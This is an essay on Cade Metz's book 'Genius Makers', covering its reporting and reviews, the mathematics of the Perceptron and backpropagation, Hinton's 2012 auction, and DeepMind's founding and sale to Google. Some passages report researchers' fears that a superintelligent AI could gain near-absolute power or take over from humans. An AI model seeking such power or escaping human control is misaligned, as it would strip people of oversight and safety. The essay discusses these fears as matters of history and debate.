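# Cade Metz's Genius Makers (2021): its history of the deep learning race and of AI safety in the first labs

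## What the book is, how it was reported and how reviewers received it

*Genius Makers*, by Cade Metz, is a history of the researchers who kept believing in neural networks when that branch of artificial intelligence was unfashionable, and who then took the technology into the world's largest technology companies. Dutton published it in March 2021 with the subtitle *The Mavericks Who Brought AI to Google, Facebook, and the World*. After a prologue set in December 2012, Metz goes back to a machine that the US Navy demonstrated in 1958, but most of the book covers the 2010s. In that decade Google, Facebook, Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu competed for the same few researchers, and two laboratories, DeepMind and OpenAI, announced much larger aims.

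The book centres on Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis. Hinton, a British-born professor at the University of Toronto, spent decades on programs that learn skills from examples, such as recognising speech or the objects in a photograph. Hassabis, a London chess prodigy who became a game designer and then a neuroscientist, co-founded DeepMind to build a machine that could do anything the human brain can do. In his New York Times review, *Can Humans Be Replaced by Machines?* (2021), the journalist James Fallows picked out a passage in which Metz writes that Hassabis thought a machine beyond human intelligence was possible and perhaps dangerous, but many years away, and that he wanted to use the calm years to prepare.

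Metz studied English and took computer science courses at Duke University, and worked for PC Magazine, The Register and Wired before he joined the New York Times. His father, an IBM engineer, raised him on stories about the first supermarket barcodes and the protesters who thought they were the sign of the beast. According to Hackford (2021), in *Idealists, Big Tech, and AI*, Metz got the idea for the book in Seoul in 2016, where he watched DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go.

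### The terms

A neural network is a program made of many simple calculations whose strengths, called weights, come from examples rather than being set by hand. Deep learning trains networks with many layers of these calculations, each feeding the next, on large amounts of data. Metz's first chapter is about an early neural network, the Perceptron, built by Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell. In 1958 Rosenblatt fed a computer cards with a small square marked on the left or on the right. At first the program could not tell them apart, but after another fifty cards it almost always could.

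Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can. Building it is the stated goal of both DeepMind and OpenAI. Superintelligence is a machine far more capable than humans at nearly every such task. AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, including the loss of human control over it.

### How Metz reported it

In a note at the back of the book, quoted by the book blogger Mal Warwick, Metz says he interviewed more than four hundred people over eight years, most of them more than once, and then did over a hundred interviews specifically for the book. Calum Chace, a writer on AI, reported in his review that Metz did 400 interviews over eight years for Wired and the New York Times, plus another 100 for the book. The total must be well above Chace's figure, because Metz was counting people rather than interviews for those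 eight years. Thirty pages of notes follow the text, together with a timeline and a list of sixty-one "Players".

In the acknowledgments Metz describes a book "not about the technology of AI but about the people building it", a line that Norman (2022), in a journal review also titled *Genius Makers*, treated as the key to the whole. That focus also explains Metz's method. Much of the book narrates scenes he did not witness, which he reconstructed from interviews or documents. For the 1958 demonstration he had newspaper reports and Rosenblatt's own later writing, which any reader can look up, but for private meetings of the 2010s he relied on interviews with people who were there.

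The prologue tells how Hinton auctioned his three-person company in December 2012. In *The Stories Behind the Rise of AI*, an episode of the machine learning podcast Gradient Dissent, host Lukas Biewald told Metz that this was the one anecdote in the book he did not entirely believe. Metz replied that it was wholly true and that he had gathered it in pieces over months, maybe years. The price was among the hardest facts to confirm. Some participants would not give him a detail themselves but confirmed it once he had learned it from someone else.

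This is ordinary practice for narrative journalism, and it can establish who took part, roughly what happened in what order, and figures such as a price, because several people with different interests would all have to be wrong in the same way. It is much less reliable for the exact words of a conversation or for what somebody privately thought, when the witnesses are remembering across several years. A person who merely agrees with a story the reporter has just told them is also not an independent witness to it. The style can mislead readers, too. Warwick writes that Metz "arrived to interview him [Hinton] in December 2012", but that is the date of the auction, which Metz says he pieced together from what others told him.

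### What the parts cover

*Genius Makers* has a prologue and twenty-one chapters in four parts. "A New Kind of Machine" follows the early researchers from neglect to their first successes. "Who Owns Intelligence?" covers the companies that courted them and how those companies competed through showpieces such as self-driving cars and AlphaGo. "Turmoil" is about the harm the technology has done. The last part, "Humans Are Underrated", covers the arguments over whether machines will take over physical work and whether anyone will build AGI.

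By a rough count, the book has more chapters on bias, military contracts and disinformation than on superintelligence and AGI. The first three subjects take up four of the five chapters in "Turmoil". "Deceit" is about forged images, "Bigotry" about incidents such as the one in 2015 when Google Photos labelled Black people as gorillas, "Weaponization" about Google's work for the Pentagon, and "Impotence" about Facebook's failure to contain false news. The fifth, "Hubris", is about China. Two chapters are plainly about superintelligence and AGI. The title quotation of "Anti-Hype" expresses a fear that somebody "could produce something evil by accident", and in "Religion" the roboticist Sergey Levine compares belief in AGI to a faith that drives some researchers. No chapter title refers to research on making advanced AI safe.

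Chapters vary in length, and the count understates how often AGI comes up. In *Genius Makers, An Accessible Account of How We Got Deep Learning*, published by AI and Faith, the applied mathematician Nathan Kutz observed that Metz discusses AGI throughout the book. Kutz's example is Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, Hinton's two students, who wrote with him the 2012 paper that set off the deep learning boom. In Metz's portrait, Krizhevsky regards deep learning as elaborate curve fitting, while Sutskever regards it as the basis of AGI. Metz also covers DeepMind's demand for an independent ethics board, a condition of its sale to Google.

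Metz treats superintelligence as a belief that motivates the people he writes about, and bias, weapons and false news as things that have already happened. His emphasis has not changed much since. In a later interview, Wharton's *The People Behind the Machines*, he described the urgent risks as systems that invent facts, carry bias and spread disinformation, and contrasted these with the headlines about runaway superintelligence.

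### The reviews

Reviewers mostly liked the book, though with more reservations than the publisher's page of praise suggests. The page quotes Fallows as saying that it "valuably suggests a framework for the right questions", but his sentence was about two books, Metz's and Kevin Roose's *Futureproof*, both by reporters at the newspaper he was writing for. The page also quotes him as saying that *Genius Makers* is about the people who built the AI world, but omits what followed, "more than about the technology itself, or its good and bad effects". The publisher kept the praise for colour, access and research from John Thornhill's Financial Times review, *Genius Makers, by Cade Metz*, but left out his complaint that Metz had hardly explored some of the most contentious issues "to the depth they deserve".

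Gilbey's (2021) review for Times Higher Education, also titled *Genius Makers*, is the most useful source on the book's accuracy. He had met and interviewed at least four of the people on Metz's list, recognised them in the portraits, and inferred that the wider narrative was probably just as sound. His recognition is good evidence for the portraits but weaker evidence for the narrative, since a writer can describe a person's manner accurately and still get the facts of a meeting wrong.

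Softky (2021) wrote the warmest review, *The Unbearable Shallowness of "Deep AI"*, calling the book the first to chronicle the rise of this kind of AI and the last anyone would need. He disclosed that he knew Metz and had been his colleague at The Register, and he gave much of the article to his own theory of the brain. Chace's review contradicts Softky's claim that none of Metz's dozens of geniuses looks bad. Chace found Marvin Minsky, the critic of early neural networks, "something of a villain" in the story and noticed Metz's coolness towards Google's Eric Schmidt.

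In the Washington Post review *The minds behind AI, and the bidding war for it*, Smith (2021) praised the portraits but warned that "People are left out, and contributions are overlooked", which he thought would bother only readers who already knew the outlines of the story. Metz would probably not dispute this. When asked on Gradient Dissent who had missed out on credit, he named Jürgen Schmidhuber, a researcher who has long complained of being denied it. He also said that the famous names owed much of their fame to the giant companies behind them, which are good at producing narratives. This is a fair point, but an awkward one for Metz's book, because most of its main characters worked for those companies.

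Chace's first complaint was that Metz does not try hard enough to explain how the technology works. Metz repeats the physicist Richard Feynman's remark that work simple enough to explain to a layman would not have earned a Nobel Prize. Chace replied with another Feynman remark, that anyone who cannot explain a thing simply has not understood it. Others disagreed. Seth Stern, who described himself as technologically unsavvy, wrote in The Christian Science Monitor's *Machines that learn* that Metz had translated the jargon perfectly. Biewald, who sells tools to machine-learning engineers, thought Metz went into more detail than he himself would have dared in a book for a mass audience, and found the detail "remarkably accurate".

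The first chapter allows a small test. Rosenblatt's Mark I, finished in 1960, looked at printed letters through 400 photocells. In Metz's explanation, a spot that is black more often than white on cards showing the letter A receives a high weight, and the machine recognises an A when most of the highly weighted spots are black. Write *x* = 1 for a black spot and *x* = 0 for a white one, and the rule is to answer "A" whenever the sum

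*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₄₀₀*x*₄₀₀

exceeds some threshold. As a picture of how such a machine decides, that is good. It is less good on how the machine learns. The procedure for which the Perceptron became known changes the weights only after a wrong answer, raising those of the active inputs when the machine has missed an A and lowering them when it has seen an A that was not there. Metz does write that the Perceptron adjusted its calculations after mistakes, but counting black spots is a different procedure, and a reader could not work out the real one from his pages. (In the actual Mark I, moreover, the adjustable weights belonged to a layer of intermediate units behind the photocells.) So Stern could follow the story, and Chace was still right to want more.

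His other complaint was that Metz never gives his own assessment of how far AI had advanced. Reviewers contradict one another on this point. *AI's humble beginnings and potentially sinister future* (Los Angeles Times, 2021) says Metz "clearly sides" with those who think AGI may never come, or not for a long time. Kirkus, a trade magazine, found a convincing case that "genuine AI is…on the horizon", though the pause is obviously a joke, and its reviewer added that today's networks do not think. Thornhill thought the researchers' ambition to build AGI had gone largely unchallenged.

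Metz was pleased by the disagreement. "My aim is not to judge", he told Biewald, who had found the ending understated and rather doubtful about AGI. He wanted to show where each camp was coming from and let the reader decide. He had tried to write for both researchers and the general public, and he knew that the researchers ranged from people who saw only mathematics to people with something like a religion. But in the same interview he said that the claims of the previous ten years had been repeatedly overinflated, and he complained that journalists passed them on. At the Computer History Museum that month he said that AI was not even close to general human intelligence. He also showed his view in the book by putting a chapter called "Religion" in a part called "Humans Are Underrated", and the Los Angeles Times reviewer probably read him correctly. Chace wanted an argued verdict, and he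 was right that the book doesn't have one.

In March 2021 Metz told Biewald that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, was impressive but that it was really hard to see a practical use for it. OpenAI released ChatGPT, built on a successor to that model, about twenty months later.

The small number of women partly reflects the field and partly reflects selection. Warwick named seven people as central to the book, all of them men, but he chose them from Metz's sixty-one. Thornhill, whose criticism was more exact, granted that Metz records the protests of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, two AI ethics researchers whom Google had recently dismissed, and Gebru's count of six Black people, all men, among 5,500 at one AI conference. But he thought Metz did not fully spell out the consequences of what Mitchell called the "sea of dudes". Metz does spell out one of them. As the Los Angeles Times reviewer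 noted, he traces racist errors in image recognition partly to the overwhelmingly white and male field that chose the training pictures. Still, Stern agreed with Thornhill about the book's balance, writing that Metz attends less to the ethics of AI than to how the researchers got to the present moment.

### The Slate Star Codex article

Some readers concerned with AI safety distrust Metz because of an article unrelated to the book. The New York Times published the article, "Silicon Valley's Safe Space", on 13 February 2021, a month before the book came out. It was about the blog Slate Star Codex and the Rationalists, a community interested in clear reasoning, many of whom are also interested in the dangers of advanced AI. The blog's author, a psychiatrist who wrote as Scott Alexander, had taken it offline the previous June because Metz intended to print his full name. Metz wrote that Alexander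 had aligned himself in one post with Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, and Metz also reminded readers of Murray's claims about race and IQ. Alexander replied on his new blog that the post was about poverty, and that Metz had implied an agreement about race that the post did not contain. Three years later Zack M. Davis, a blogger from the same community, raised the objection with Metz in a recorded interview, and Metz defended the article.

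The dispute concerns an article, not *Genius Makers*, and does not show that any date, price or meeting in the book is wrong. Safety-minded readers still weigh it when judging the book because the subjects overlap. Metz wrote in the article that two prominent AI labs had grown out of the Rationalist movement, and those labs, DeepMind and OpenAI, are central to the book. These readers also accuse him of placing true statements side by side to lead people to a false conclusion, which matters for the book because he does not argue his case openly there and so relies heavily on how he arranges his material.

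## Hinton's 2012 auction and the return of neural networks

### The Perceptron and its critic

The Perceptron already contained the central idea of what Hinton sold in 2012, a machine that corrects its own weights after mistakes. A simplified Mark I, with one adjustable weight for each of its 400 photocells, shows how this works. Start every weight at zero, and let the machine answer "A" whenever the weights of the blackened spots add up to more than zero. Show it an A that blackens 60 spots. The sum is zero, so the machine misses the A, and the rule raises each of those 60 weights to 1. Now show it an H that blackens 70 spots, 30 of them the same as for the A. The sum is 30, the machine wrongly answers "A", and the rule lowers all 70 weights by 1. The 30 shared spots fall back to 0, the 40 that only the H uses go to −1, and the 30 that only the A uses stay at 1. After that the A scores 30,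 the H scores −40, and the machine gets both right. In symbols, each correction is

*w*ᵢ ← *w*ᵢ + (*t* − *y*)*x*ᵢ

where *xᵢ* is 1 or 0 as before, *t* is 1 if the card really shows an A and 0 if it doesn't, and *y* is the machine's answer in the same code. After a right answer *t* − *y* is zero and nothing changes.

With the real machine, a technician supplied *t* by indicating whether its answer was right. Metz writes that Rosenblatt proved the skill was learned by pulling out a few wires. When he put them back, the machine performed poorly until it was trained on more cards. But it was only marginally good at recognizing printed letters and could not handle handwriting.

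Rosenblatt had promised far more than this, including machines that would explore distant planets. By 1962 he was blaming reporters for the excitement and insisting that he aimed to understand natural intelligence rather than invent an artificial kind. Metz treats him sympathetically in the book, but said on the podcast Gradient Dissent that Rosenblatt had clearly made inflated claims himself.

Marvin Minsky, who had attended the same New York high school as Rosenblatt, helped found artificial intelligence as a field at a Dartmouth College conference in 1956. By the mid-1960s he doubted that neural networks could do anything beyond Rosenblatt's simple tasks. In a passage Will Byrnes quoted in his Goodreads review of an advance copy of the book, Minsky interrupts a speaker at a 1966 conference to ask why an intelligent young man would waste his time "with something like this".

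Minsky had once built a neural network called SNARC, and Metz writes that it used a few parts from an old B-52 bomber. This is a small mistake that doesn't affect his story. According to Oregon State University's *A Brief History of AI*, Minsky built the machine in 1951, and the B-52 did not fly until 1952. In other histories, and in Byrnes, the bomber is a B-24 from the Second World War.

In 1969 Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert supported the doubts with mathematics. They showed that a basic perceptron cannot compute "exclusive or", and they argued that computers were too weak for large networks, according to Indiana University's *History of deep learning (and some videos)*. To compute "exclusive or", a perceptron with two photocells would have to answer yes only when exactly one of them is black. If neither is black, the sum is zero and the answer must be no, so the threshold *θ*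 cannot be negative. If only one is black, the answer must be yes, so the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ must each exceed *θ*. But then *w*₁ + *w*₂ exceeds 2*θ*, which is at least *θ*, so the machine will also answer yes when both are black, and no training can find weights that avoid this.

### What backpropagation and many layers added

Two intermediate units solve the problem. One switches on when at least one photocell is black, the other only when both are, and the machine answers yes when the first is on and the second is off. Engineers call such units "hidden" because they lie between the input and the output. They are difficult to train because a technician can tell the machine that its final answer was wrong, but not what a hidden unit should have done.

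Backpropagation gets round this by working out how much each hidden weight contributed to the final error. First, the abrupt threshold has to go, and a smooth function *f* takes its place, so that a small change in a weight makes a small change in the output. Suppose that hidden unit *j* receives a weighted sum *sⱼ* from the inputs and passes *f*(*sⱼ*) to the output through a weight *vⱼ*, and that the output *y* is the sum of these contributions. If the error is *E* = ½(*y* − *t*)², the chain rule of calculus gives, for the weight *wᵢⱼ* from input *i* to hidden unit *j*,

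∂*E*/∂*w*ᵢⱼ = (*y* − *t*) · *v*ⱼ · *f*′(*s*ⱼ) · *x*ᵢ

A weight's contribution to the error is the size of the mistake multiplied by the influence of its hidden unit on the output, how responsive that unit was at the time, and the strength of the input. Training then shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. With more layers, the calculation continues backwards in the same way, and each layer reuses the products already calculated for the layer above it. Without this reuse, a network with millions of weights would be impractically slow to train.

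Hinton published the backpropagation method in 1986 with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams. In the 1970s, according to The New Yorker's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, he had filled notebooks with drawings of networks and wondered how a few hundred artificial neurons could store a concept. Backpropagation gave him a partial answer, since a network could now form its own intermediate features without a programmer choosing them. With many layers, later features could build on earlier ones.

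Then progress stalled. Networks with many layers, which should have given the best results, were very hard to train, and many researchers concluded that trying was futile. Hinton and his students later thought the method had been sound and had needed only far more labelled examples and computing power.

The years that followed are the emotional core of the book's early chapters. Chace compared them to the Chinese Communists' Long March, which lasted one year, while Hinton's struggle lasted three decades. Yann LeCun, a French researcher, worked from 1989 on convolutional networks, which look for the same small pattern everywhere in an image. Yoshua Bengio kept working on neural networks in Montreal. The University of Toronto refused for years to hire a second researcher to work with Hinton, who imagined his colleagues thinking that "One crazy person working on this was enough". Researchers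 disguised their papers by leaving out the words "neural network". Biewald, who was at Stanford's AI laboratory in 2003 and 2004, remembers the same contempt. He recalls that serious people there used other methods and thought the name "neural net" was hype. His memory is useful support for Metz's account because the winners of such a dispute have reason to exaggerate how isolated they were.

### The ImageNet result

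ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, and programs in its yearly contest had to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered a convolutional network in 2012 and described it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. The network had 60 million adjustable weights in eight layers and learned from 1.2 million pictures. Training took five to six days on two video-game graphics cards. The team also used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers for each training picture, so that no unit can rely on particular other units.

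The contest counted an answer as wrong if the correct label was not among the program's top five guesses. By that measure, the Toronto entry had an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Hinton and his students later wrote that they had "almost halved" the error, a slight overstatement of a 42% reduction.

The winning figure came from combining the predictions of seven networks, some of them trained on extra pictures from the previous year's collection. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) shows the results separately and lists Gunji and colleagues as the runner-up. A single network without the extra pictures had an error rate of 18.2%, still eight percentage points better than the runner-up, so the victory did not depend on combining networks.

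The importance of depth is less clear. The Toronto team found that removing any one of the five convolutional layers made the results worse, and took this as a sign that depth was important. The 2013 researchers removed two of the middle layers and saw a relatively small difference.

### The auction

Metz published his account of the sale as an excerpt in Wired, *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy* (2021). Days after the paper appeared, Kai Yu, a Baidu researcher who knew Hinton from a workshop in Canada, put him in touch with a Baidu vice president, who offered $12 million for a few years' work by Hinton and his two students. Baidu agreed to let Hinton look for other offers first. He and his students realised that a technology company would pay much more to buy a firm than to hire three academics, so they founded DNNresearch, which had no products and no plans for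 any. A Toronto lawyer told Hinton that he could hire a professional negotiator, at the risk of annoying the buyers, or hold an auction.

Baidu, Google, Microsoft and the two-year-old DeepMind took part in the auction. Hinton ran it in December 2012 from room 731 of Harrah's casino hotel at Lake Tahoe, where the field was holding its annual conference. The companies bid by email, and he didn't tell them who the other bidders were. After each bid, the others had an hour to raise it by at least $1 million, and if nobody did, the auction ended.

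DeepMind offered its own shares instead of cash and soon dropped out. As the price climbed to $15 million and then $20 million, Microsoft left and came back. At about $22 million Hinton paused the auction to talk to one of the bidders, and half an hour later Microsoft dropped out again, leaving only Baidu and Google. Bids tended to arrive in the last minute or two of the hour allowed, and Hinton eventually cut the time to 30 minutes. Close to midnight, at $44 million, he stopped for the night. The next day he emailed to say that the restart would be late, and about an hour later he emailed again to say that the auction was over. He had chosen Google, whose bidders thought he was joking because the price was still rising.

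Emails showing times and amounts would have established much of this account, even for bidders who saw only their own side. Other parts rest on Hinton's word. Metz attributes to him the story that Microsoft objected to his use of Gmail because Google might read the bids. Hinton also said that he feared looking "old and decrepit", so he made his students hide the damp towels and ironing board of his home-made humidifier whenever Yu visited. Only three people were in the room for most of these scenes, and all three went to work for the winning bidder.

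Hinton's motive is the most important point on which readers have to take his word. Metz writes that Hinton cared more about finding the right home for his research than about getting the highest price, and that he later admitted he had wanted Google all along. This fits his conduct, since he gave up money that Baidu seemed ready to pay. It also means that the auction was less open than its rules suggest. Yu had guessed as much, since Hinton's back trouble would have kept him from travelling to China.

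### The version with documents

In December 2023 Metz and three colleagues at the New York Times wrote about the auction again in *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), citing documents that detailed it. Their account agrees with the book on the bidders, the final price and the choice of Google, but differs on Microsoft. In the book Microsoft leaves for good soon after the pause at about $22 million, while in the article it quits as the price passes $30 million, rejoins at $37 million and then drops out again.

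Both versions have Microsoft leaving twice and returning once, so Metz's sources probably remembered the pattern correctly and the amounts wrongly, as people often do after years. The article is the better guide, but it mentions the documents in the sentence about the bids of $20 million and $25 million, and a reader has to assume that Microsoft's later moves come from the same papers. It also doesn't mention that its account differs from the book's.

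The change weakens one of Metz's larger points, at least for this auction. On Gradient Dissent he contrasted Google and Facebook, which jumped at deep learning, with Microsoft, which held back even though it had seen Hinton's methods work on speech in its own laboratory. Microsoft fits that contrast much better if it gave up at half the final price than if it came back at $37 million, three times Baidu's opening offer.

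A smaller disagreement concerns Baidu. In a newspaper article, Metz and colleagues wrote that Hinton "turned Baidu down" and then thought of an auction. In the book, he never refuses Baidu's $12 million offer but asks permission to see what others would pay. The article may be compressing the story, and Baidu took part in the bidding either way. But the book's version is more informative because it explains why Baidu was still willing to bid and why the idea of a sale came up.

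### Schmidhuber's objection

Metz writes that research on neural networks had almost ended by the early 1970s. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist who has worked on them since the 1980s, thinks this familiar story is wrong and gives Hinton, LeCun and Bengio credit that belongs to others. In *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022), he argues that the work never stopped, especially outside English-speaking countries.

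Schmidhuber bases his case on dates. In 1965, four years before Minsky and Papert's book, Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa trained networks with many layers in Soviet Ukraine. They added one layer at a time and pruned the units that did not help. In Japan, Shun-ichi Amari proposed training all the layers together in 1967, and Kunihiko Fukushima designed the basic convolutional network in 1979. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finn, published backpropagation in 1970, and Paul Werbos proposed using it to train neural networks in 1982. Schmidhuber complains that several of those who republished the method later in the 1980s cited none of this, even in later surveys. His own group's convolutional network, DanNet, had won four image contests in a row before Krizhevsky's won ImageNet in 2012.

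Some critics have told Schmidhuber that he is part of this history and so cannot be its historian. He answers that he knows the subject better than most and has a duty to record it, even if that looks like a conflict of interest. Others say that backpropagation is only the chain rule, which Leibniz published in 1676. He replies that it is an efficient way of applying the chain rule to a large network, and that many inefficient ways exist. He is right about that, since the efficiency makes training possible. Metz responded more mildly, saying that he felt for Schmidhuber, but that everybody in the field builds on everybody else, and that Krizhevsky's network used a modified version of LeCun's algorithm.

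Schmidhuber has much the stronger argument about who published first, because anyone can check the dates. His case is weaker on influence. He grants that Rumelhart and his co-authors showed by experiment that backpropagation can produce useful features in hidden layers, which was a real contribution even if the algorithm was old. The charge of missing citations does not fit the ImageNet paper well either. "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" cites Dan Cireşan, who built DanNet, and compares its design with his, and a prologue to the reprinted version credits several groups with discovering backpropagation. Schmidhuber also finds early forms of many later inventions in his own work of 1990 and 1991, but a reader may accept his dates for Linnainmaa without accepting all these resemblances.

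Metz's choice of the three men is reasonable for his purposes, because the Toronto result led Baidu to approach Hinton within days. But his book is a history of who persuaded the companies, so it isn't a reliable guide to who invented what.

### What Hinton, Bengio and LeCun think now

At the end of the book, Hinton has doubts about AGI. By Biewald's account, he wonders whether anyone would want a vacuum cleaner with general intelligence. Metz adds that Hinton was changing his mind about other things, and had come to value reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error. He and LeCun invested in Covariant, a robotics company that worked on it. Metz sets LeCun against Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of deep learning, and portrays Bengio as the one who stayed furthest from the companies, despite a partnership with Microsoft.

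Hinton left Google in 2023 and has since spent much of his time warning the public about AI. In the University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* (2026), he named three kinds of harm: misuse by criminals and other bad actors, massive job losses, and AI itself taking over. He thought AI would probably become smarter than people within the next few decades, and complained that 99% of corporate investment went into making models smarter and 1% into safety. The announcement also reported a $700,000 gift from the Good Ventures foundation to support this work.

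This is a long way from the vacuum cleaner, but it may not be a complete reversal. According to the publisher of Hinton and Barss's *Smarter Than Us*, due in January 2027, Hinton had believed for decades that machines would eventually surpass people, and was surprised by how soon it might happen. If so, the doubts Metz recorded were about whether AGI was near or worth pursuing, and Hinton has changed his mind mainly about how much time is left. But a publisher's summary is weak evidence of an author's past views, and this one helps promote the book.

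Bengio has moved in the same direction and changed his research to match. He chaired the International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts published in January 2025. That June he launched LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI that explains and predicts without pursuing its own goals.

LeCun disagrees with both of them. In Fortune's *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers preposterous* (2023), he argued that people were imagining catastrophes because they had the language models of the time in mind. He agreed that such models were unsafe, but said they were "not the future" and expected them to fade within a few years. Quartz reported that in 2025 he told an interviewer that even the intelligence of a cat was "very far" away. He has since left Meta and started a company, AMI Labs, to pursue a different approach. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, in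 2026 he still saw no path to human-level intelligence through language models, though he granted that they were superhuman at translation and some coding.

In 2023, LeCun forecast that something else would replace language models. He never claimed that the models themselves were safe, so his reassurance depended on this forecast, which has failed. Three years later, he was still trying to persuade the industry to build the replacement.

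## DeepMind's founding and its sale to Google

DeepMind was a London start-up without a product when it dropped out of Hinton's auction in December 2012. Thirteen months later, Google bought it for $650 million, according to Metz and other reports. That was almost fifteen times the price of DNNresearch. The founders made Google accept two conditions on the use of their technology. Much of what happened to those conditions came after *Genius Makers* was published.

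### The founders

Metz begins the company's story at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit of University College London, where Hassabis met Shane Legg, a researcher from New Zealand. The third founder, Mustafa Suleyman, was not a scientist. He knew Hassabis through Hassabis's younger brother, and had left Oxford to help start a telephone helpline for young Muslims.

Legg had written about the dangers of superintelligence before DeepMind existed. He took his doctorate at the Swiss institute where Schmidhuber was a director, and finished his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, in 2008. It uses a definition that he had worked out with his supervisor, Marcus Hutter, in which intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. As a formula, the intelligence *Υ* of an agent *π* is

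*Υ*(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) · *V*(*π*, *μ*)

The sum runs over every environment *μ* that a computer could simulate. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Simpler environments count for more, so one that takes 10 bits to describe has 1,024 times the weight of one that takes 20. But no single environment counts for much, so an agent can get a high score only by doing well in a great many. Nobody can calculate *K* in general, so the formula is a definition of intelligence rather than a practical test.

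The formula does not measure whether the rewards are worth having. Legg was worried because a machine with a very high score would be extremely good at achieving whatever it was rewarded for. He wrote that such a machine would come close to "absolute power", and that people should prepare for it well before it seemed imminent.

### The first money

In 2010 Hassabis and Legg went to America to look for an investor. Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), describes how they found one. According to the summary in the newsletter Millicosm's *Book Review*, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected superhuman machines, and introduced him to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher and a leader of the Rationalists. Yudkowsky then introduced them both to the technology investor Peter Thiel.

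Metz and colleagues also credit Yudkowsky with the introduction to Thiel. They write that Hassabis saw a chessboard at a cocktail party in Thiel's San Francisco town house. Hassabis had once been the world's second-best player under 14, and he knew that Thiel loved the game. "I was preparing for that meeting for a year", he told them. Thiel and his venture capital firm, Founders Fund, soon agreed to invest £1.4 million (about $2.25 million at the time), becoming DeepMind's first major investor.

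The introduction is well supported, but the chess story comes from Hassabis, and it explains how he got Thiel's attention better than why the firm invested. According to Shortform's (2026) summary of an interview with Mallaby, the credit belongs to Luke Nosek, one of Thiel's partners, who championed the investment when most people thought AI was a dead end. The summary is a weak source, since it misspells Nosek's name, but if it is right, chess mattered less than Hassabis's story suggests.

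These accounts only partly support Metz's claim, in his article about Slate Star Codex, that DeepMind grew out of the Rationalist movement. Legg moved in Rationalist circles, and Yudkowsky helped DeepMind's founders reach Thiel, so Rationalists did help the company get its first money. But Mallaby writes that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd", in a passage quoted in a *Book review* on LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky founded.

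### Should the people who fear AGI build it?

According to Metz and colleagues, the founders believed that their understanding of the risks put them in a unique position to protect the world. This argument depends on two assumptions, that somebody will eventually build AGI and that whoever builds it first will greatly influence what follows. If both are true, it is better for a group that understands the danger to build AGI first than for one that doesn't, so people who fear AGI should try to be first.

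Hassabis also hoped there would be only one serious project, which would have no competitors and so no reason to rush. Mallaby reports that Hassabis imagined gathering an elite group of scientists in a secluded research centre, something like the Manhattan Project, to concentrate on making superintelligence safe. Mallaby calls this the "singleton" scenario.

The problem with the founders' argument is that any group can think itself the careful one and use the argument to justify joining in. Each new arrival then gives the others a reason to hurry. Metz and his colleagues call it a paradox that those who profess the greatest fear of AI are often the keenest to build it and profit from it. Suleyman told them that he saw no contradiction. He said the technology would bring huge benefits and the goal was to reduce the harm, not to stop or pause development.

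His reply is a good answer to someone who wants to abandon the technology altogether, but it doesn't address the race, because a laboratory can work hard on reducing harm and still make its rivals less careful. Suppose a careless laboratory, working alone, has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. Then a careful one joins and both hurry, so the risk becomes 30% if the careless laboratory wins and 10% if the careful one does. The careful laboratory reduces the overall risk by joining only if its chance of winning is above 50%.

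If the race would have happened anyway, DeepMind added little to the danger by entering it. Mallaby leans towards thinking the race was inevitable, according to the LessWrong *Book review*. The review disagrees, pointing out that countries more hostile to each other than America and China are today have agreed on nuclear non-proliferation. That shows an agreement was possible, but hardly that anyone could have got one in 2010, when few people took AGI seriously enough to negotiate about it.

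### The sale

Hassabis had always told his employees that DeepMind would stay independent, because he thought independence was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. He changed his mind, Metz and colleagues write, when large companies began to compete for researchers and the price of Hinton's company showed how much they would pay. Mallaby puts more weight on a shortage of money. By late 2012 Thiel was unwilling to invest more because he found DeepMind too expensive and too mainstream, and Hassabis disliked spending his time on fundraising. The two explanations are compatible, since competition for staff made independence more expensive just as DeepMind's main backer became unwilling to invest more.

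By the end of that year Google and Facebook were both trying to buy the company, according to three people who spoke to Metz and his colleagues. Larry Page, Google's chief executive, had seen DeepMind's program play Atari games such as Breakout and Space Invaders. The program received only the screen image and the score, and learned by trial and error which moves tended to raise the score later. The same design could learn several games, a small step towards the range of environments in Legg's formula. Elon Musk, who had invested in DeepMind after a conversation with Hassabis about Mars, may have increased Page's interest by boasting to Page about the investment.

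The founders told Google and Facebook that nobody could use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists must oversee its AGI technology. Google agreed to both conditions. Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg offered the founders a bigger payout but would not accept the conditions. According to the newspaper article, this is why DeepMind went to Google.

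*Genius Makers* already reported the demand for an ethics board, and also that the founders would have made about twice as much from Facebook's offer as from Google's, so they were not simply after money. But that figure is the founders' own payout, not the price of the company, and the two can differ greatly if a buyer gives founders large personal bonuses. The LessWrong reviewer writes that Facebook offered more to buy DeepMind, which may be a loose description of the same difference in payout.

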